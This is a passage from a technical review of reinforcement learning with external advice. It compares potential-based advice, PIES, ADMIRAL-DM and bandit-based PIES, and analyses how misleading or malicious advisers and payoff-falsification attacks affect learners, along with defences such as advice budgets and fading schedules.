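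Few advisers can express what they know as potentials. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan, who is also a co-author of the PIES paper, proposed with colleagues a way to convert any bonus into one. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, learns Φ much as PIES does, but adds the difference between successive values to the learner's reward:

$$F = \Phi_t(s,a) - \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s',a')$$

Once Φ has settled, this equals the adviser's original bonus on average. The Q-values the learner acquires are then its true Q-values plus Φ, so to recover the best policy it must subtract the current Φ before comparing actions. The 2015 method instead subtracted the starting value of Φ, which was zero and so corrected nothing.

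In the two-branch example, an adviser that adds a bonus of 10 for the bad action raises that action's learned value to 10.9, above the good action's 9. More exploration doesn't help, because both values are correct for the altered reward. Subtracting the current Φ from the learned values restores the original 0.9 and 9.

### Tests with good and bad advice

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a 2-by-2 grid. The learner received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, and each episode lasted at most 100 steps. A bad adviser gave a bonus of 1 for moves away from the goal, the same as the reward for reaching it, and the learner could collect this bonus repeatedly. Over 50 runs, dynamic potential-based advice did not converge to the best policy, even when they raised the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5.

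The corrected version found the best policy, but it lost the benefit of good advice. When the adviser rewarded moves toward the goal, the learner was slower than one with no adviser, because Φ keeps growing while the learner is still using it. If the learner received bonuses based on a value of 0.4 and now subtracts 0.6, the advised action looks 0.2 worse than it should.

PIES avoided both problems. With bad advice it found the best policy on the same grid, and with good advice it learned faster than plain Sarsa, though Behboudian and colleagues describe the speed-up on such a small task as "not remarkable". The gain was clearer with good advice on a 20-by-20 grid, over 50 runs, and in pole balancing, over 30 runs. The paper gives these results as learning curves and reports no single figure for the improvement. It does report which fade worked best:

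| Task | Advice | Values of *C* tried | Best *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-by-2 grid | Bad | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 |
| 2-by-2 grid | Good | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 50 |
| 20-by-20 grid | Good | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 100 |
| Pole balancing | Good | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 200 |

The bad adviser in the 2-by-2 grid gives nearly reward-matched advice, since moves toward and away from the goal both earn 0 except on the final step. This makes the result relevant here, but the grid is so small that a learner can easily reach the goal by accident. The result does not show how long recovery would take in a task that requires several correct moves in a row.

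The researchers also chose *C* separately for good and bad advice, after seeing how each setting performed. A learner that doesn't know whether its adviser is honest can't do this. The same team later repeated the bad-advice test with slower fades. Even with *C* = 50, the learner found the best policy soon after the advice lost its influence, so the wrong setting only delayed it.

### Fading advice in a group of learners

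ADMIRAL-DM, the 2021 algorithm by Subramanian and colleagues, similarly phases out advice when several agents learn at once. Each agent follows its adviser with probability ε′, acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes its highest-valued action. Both probabilities fall linearly after each episode, so the adviser has no influence after a finite time. As in PIES, the agent updates its Q-values from its own rewards.

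The starting value of ε′ can come from a trial of the adviser beforehand. The formula compares the total reward in the trial with the total under a random adviser and the highest total possible:

$$\varepsilon'_0 = \frac{\text{adviser} - \text{random}}{\text{maximum} - \text{random}}$$

If the totals are 60, 20 and 100, the agent follows the adviser half the time at first. An adviser that behaves well only during the trial would start with too much influence, but that influence would decline on the same schedule as any other adviser's.

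The pseudocode may weaken this defence. The agent draws one random number, follows the adviser if the number is below ε′, and explores only if it lies between ε′ and ε. As written, this means that an agent whose ε′ is at least as large as its ε never explores at random. It chooses only between the adviser's recommendation and its own estimates, which the adviser may already have skewed. Drawing a separate random number for exploration would fix this.

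### Letting a bandit decide when to follow advice

A fixed fade lasts too long when the advice is bad and may end too early when it is good. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) instead lets the learner decide from experience whether to follow the advice. It treats this decision as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't know. At the start of each episode, the learner chooses whether to act on its Q-values or on Φ. At the end, it records the episode's total reward as the payoff of that choice.

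Standard bandit algorithms assume that each arm's average payoff stays the same. Here the learner's own arm starts badly and improves with practice, so an algorithm that favours the best record so far can stay with a mediocre adviser indefinitely. Satsangi and Behboudian propose three alternatives:

- Lazy PIES uses both arms equally often until the adviser's average return falls below the learner's own, then drops the adviser for good.
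- Racing PIES also alternates, but uses a neural network to forecast each arm's future returns. It drops the adviser only when the highest plausible forecast for the adviser is below the lowest plausible value for the learner.
- UCB-PIES uses whichever arm has the highest plausible future return in each episode.

The forecasts assume that an arm's expected return never falls as the learner uses it more. Lazy PIES and Racing PIES never drop the learner's own arm, so ordinary learning can always continue.

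Racing PIES can be slow to reach a decision. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the margin of error after *n* uses of an arm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where δ is the accepted chance of error. At δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.14 after 100 uses. To separate two arms whose returns differ by 0.1, each margin must be below 0.05, which takes about 740 uses of each arm. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes independent forecasts, while each new network trains on almost the same data as the one before it.

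In one test without a reinforcement-learning task, the adviser's arm had a constant mean reward of 0.5. The learner's arm started at 0 and rose by 0.01 with each use to a maximum of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 or 0.95. Over 1,000 episodes and ten runs, UCB-PIES identified the better arm in all four cases. An epsilon-greedy bandit stayed with the adviser even when the learner's arm would have become better. With a maximum of 0.95, always using the adviser would yield a total reward of about 500, compared with about 905 for always using the learner's arm.

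The most relevant test used a 20-by-20 grid with a penalty of 0.1 per step and a reward of 100 at the goal. A "friendly but sub-optimal" adviser sent the learner along one edge to a nearer corner, which gave a reward of only 5 and ended the episode. Because every step had the same penalty, the advised action almost always earned the same immediate reward as the best action. Following the advice earned about 3 per episode, compared with about 96 for the shortest route to the goal. The adviser still looked excellent at first, because a beginner that wandered until the 2,000-step limit scored −200.

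The epsilon-greedy bandit kept following this adviser. UCB-PIES found the best policy almost as quickly as a learner without advice, and Racing PIES found it more slowly. When an openly hostile adviser rewarded moves away from the goal, Lazy PIES dropped it from the start, and the other two methods recovered after being briefly misled.

With good advice, all three methods sped up learning on the grid and in pole balancing with deep Q-networks. Only UCB-PIES was tested on the arcade game Pong, where it needed fewer episodes than a learner without advice. The paper reports these results as curves, without summary numbers.

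### Could reward-matched advice deceive the bandit?

The bandit receives the total reward for an episode, so matching the immediate reward does not hide advice whose harm appears before the episode ends. The test with the nearer corner supports this. An adviser could still mislead the bandit in other ways.

An attacker can also target the arm that the bandit compares with advice, which is the learner's own policy. The learner updates its Q-values in advised episodes too, so bad advice can lower the return from that policy. In the two-branch example, two advised episodes are enough to make the learner prefer the bad branch. Both arms then earn 1, and the bandit's comparison gives no grounds for dropping the adviser until the learner finds the good branch by chance. This also violates the forecasts' assumption that the return from one arm does not depend on how often the learner has used the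 other.

An adviser could also give good advice at first and bad advice later. Suppose the learner earns 0.5 per episode alone, 0.8 in each of its first 100 episodes with the adviser, and 0.2 in each advised episode after that. Lazy PIES would need another 100 advised episodes before the adviser's average fell below 0.5. By then, the losses would have cancelled the earlier gains, so the adviser would have done little direct harm overall. The forecasting networks have a similar weakness. They cannot represent a falling return, so their best fit to this record is a flat line at the average.

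Occasional lies are as hard to detect here as in adviser scoring. The bandit also evaluates whole episodes, so it can't reject an adviser's advice in one state and accept it in another.

### What an advice budget guarantees

A cap on the number of advised steps limits the damage without any evidence about the adviser. Let *D* be the most expected return that a single piece of advice can cost the learner if it then goes back to its own policy. With *B* advised steps,

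$$\text{direct cost} \le B \times D$$

This follows from the way losses add up along a route. If the learner's own policy, π, stays fixed, its shortfall in an episode is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{advised steps}} \gamma^t\,\bigl(V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Steps without advice add nothing, and each advised step adds at most *D*. Discounting can only make the total smaller.

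For exactly matched advice and rewards between 0 and 1, *D* is at most γ/(1−γ), or 9 when γ is 0.9. A budget of 1,000 recommendations, the number Torrey and Taylor used in Pac-Man, then limits the total loss to 9,000. The true limit is usually lower because the return from one episode is at most 10. An adviser that uses all 1,000 recommendations within 20 episodes can reduce the learner's total return by at most 200, so it has to spread its bad advice over many episodes to do the most damage.

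The bound covers only direct losses, not those caused by what the learner mislearns. In the two-branch example, *D* is 8.1 and the learner loses 16.2 from two bad recommendations, exactly the limit. It then loses about 308 more through the habit it has learned, so the bound misses about 95% of the damage. A smaller budget still helps because it leaves less time for false preferences to form, but no formula of this kind limits the later loss.

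The learner must also count advised steps correctly. If it stores recommendations or trains a network to imitate them, every reuse adds to *B*. A fade measured in episodes doesn't strictly cap the number of advised steps, because bad advice can make episodes longer. On the 20-by-20 grid used for PIES, an episode could last up to 10,000 steps, so a fade over 100 episodes could in principle include a million advised steps. Where malicious advice is a risk, the learner should measure its fade in steps.

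### Where the guarantees stop

Convergence guarantees cover the end result of training, but not how much reward the learner loses during training or how long it takes to recover. Bahrpeyma makes the same point about potential-based shaping, whose theorems identify the best policies but do not predict how a learner behaves in finite time. The convergence theorem also stops applying if exploration ends too soon, and the exploration rate fell from 0.1 to 0 in the PIES tests on the small grid.

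The guarantees also don't extend automatically to neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment in which adding a constant to every potential measurably improved deep reinforcement learning, although in theory it should have made no difference. PIES has a practical advantage with deep learners that train on stored steps, because the stored rewards are the true ones and remain valid after the advice ends. Rewards that include a changing bonus may be out of date when the learner reuses them. However, a PIES learner's memory can contain too few examples of the actions its adviser discouraged.

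The guarantee does not cover learners that use an adviser's Q-values in their own training target. Lei's agents do this when they average their peers' estimates. ADMIRAL-AE, the adviser-evaluation algorithm by Subramanian and colleagues, does something similar by design. Its target is the reward plus the discounted value of following the adviser from the next state onward, so it learns how good the adviser's policy is instead of how to act best.

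Lei's learners could protect themselves by gradually reducing the weight of their peers' estimates in the update target to zero, then finishing training on their own estimates alone. A tabular learner would then correct the false values through ordinary updates. PIES and ADMIRAL-DM fade only the influence of advice on actions, so their tests provide no evidence about this defence.

### When faster learning is easier to poison

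Slower learning can be a defence in some settings. Yao and colleagues found this in strongly monotone games, where their attacker misleads the whole group by falsifying one player's payoffs. The attacker uses a slightly different payoff function for that player, chosen so that the false and true payoffs agree at the new equilibrium. The attacker has to falsify less and less as the players approach this equilibrium, so the faster they learn, the sooner it can almost stop.

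Suppose the players' distance from equilibrium after *t* rounds shrinks in proportion to *t* to the power −α, so a larger α means faster learning. Yao and colleagues proved that the total falsification the attack needs over *T* rounds grows no faster than *T* to the power 1 − 2α/3. They also showed that one leading algorithm, with its learning rate adjusted for each α, still reaches the true equilibrium if total falsification grows more slowly than *T* to the power 1 − α.

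| Learning speed α | Growth in falsification that is enough for the attack | Growth below which the algorithm is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | *T*^0.83 | *T*^0.75 |
| 0.15 | *T*^0.90 | *T*^0.85 |
| 0.05 | *T*^0.97 | *T*^0.95 |

Over a million rounds, the required falsification is about 100,000 for the fastest learners and 630,000 for the slowest, ignoring constant factors. Simulations of firms competing over how much to produce showed the same pattern. With ten firms, the attack on the fastest learners needed the least total falsification. Because of the gap between the two columns, it is unclear exactly how much robustness a slower algorithm gains.

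This result does not carry over directly to recommended actions, because the learner's rewards remain true. A lower learning rate would give less weight to the true observations that the learner needs to correct itself. In the two-branch example, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 would not prevent the false preference. After two bad recommendations, the bad action's value would be 0.009 instead of 0.225, still above the good action's 0. Recovery would take longer, because the learner would need about six random tries of the good action instead of two, or roughly 120 episodes instead of 40.

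The result is more relevant to poisoned value advice, which puts false numbers into the learner's updates. Suppose false advice raises a training target by 1 for ten updates. At a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate rises by 0.89, and at 0.02 it rises by only 0.18. The slower learner is less likely to change its choice between closely valued actions, but it also takes longer to remove the error once the false advice stops. If the advice never stops, both learners' estimates eventually approach the full increase of 1.

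For recommended actions, the closest parallel to this trade-off is choosing how long to take to fade out the advice. In the 2-by-2 grid, the longest fade tested worked best with the good adviser and the shortest worked best with the bad one, but the learner has to choose the length before it knows which adviser it has.
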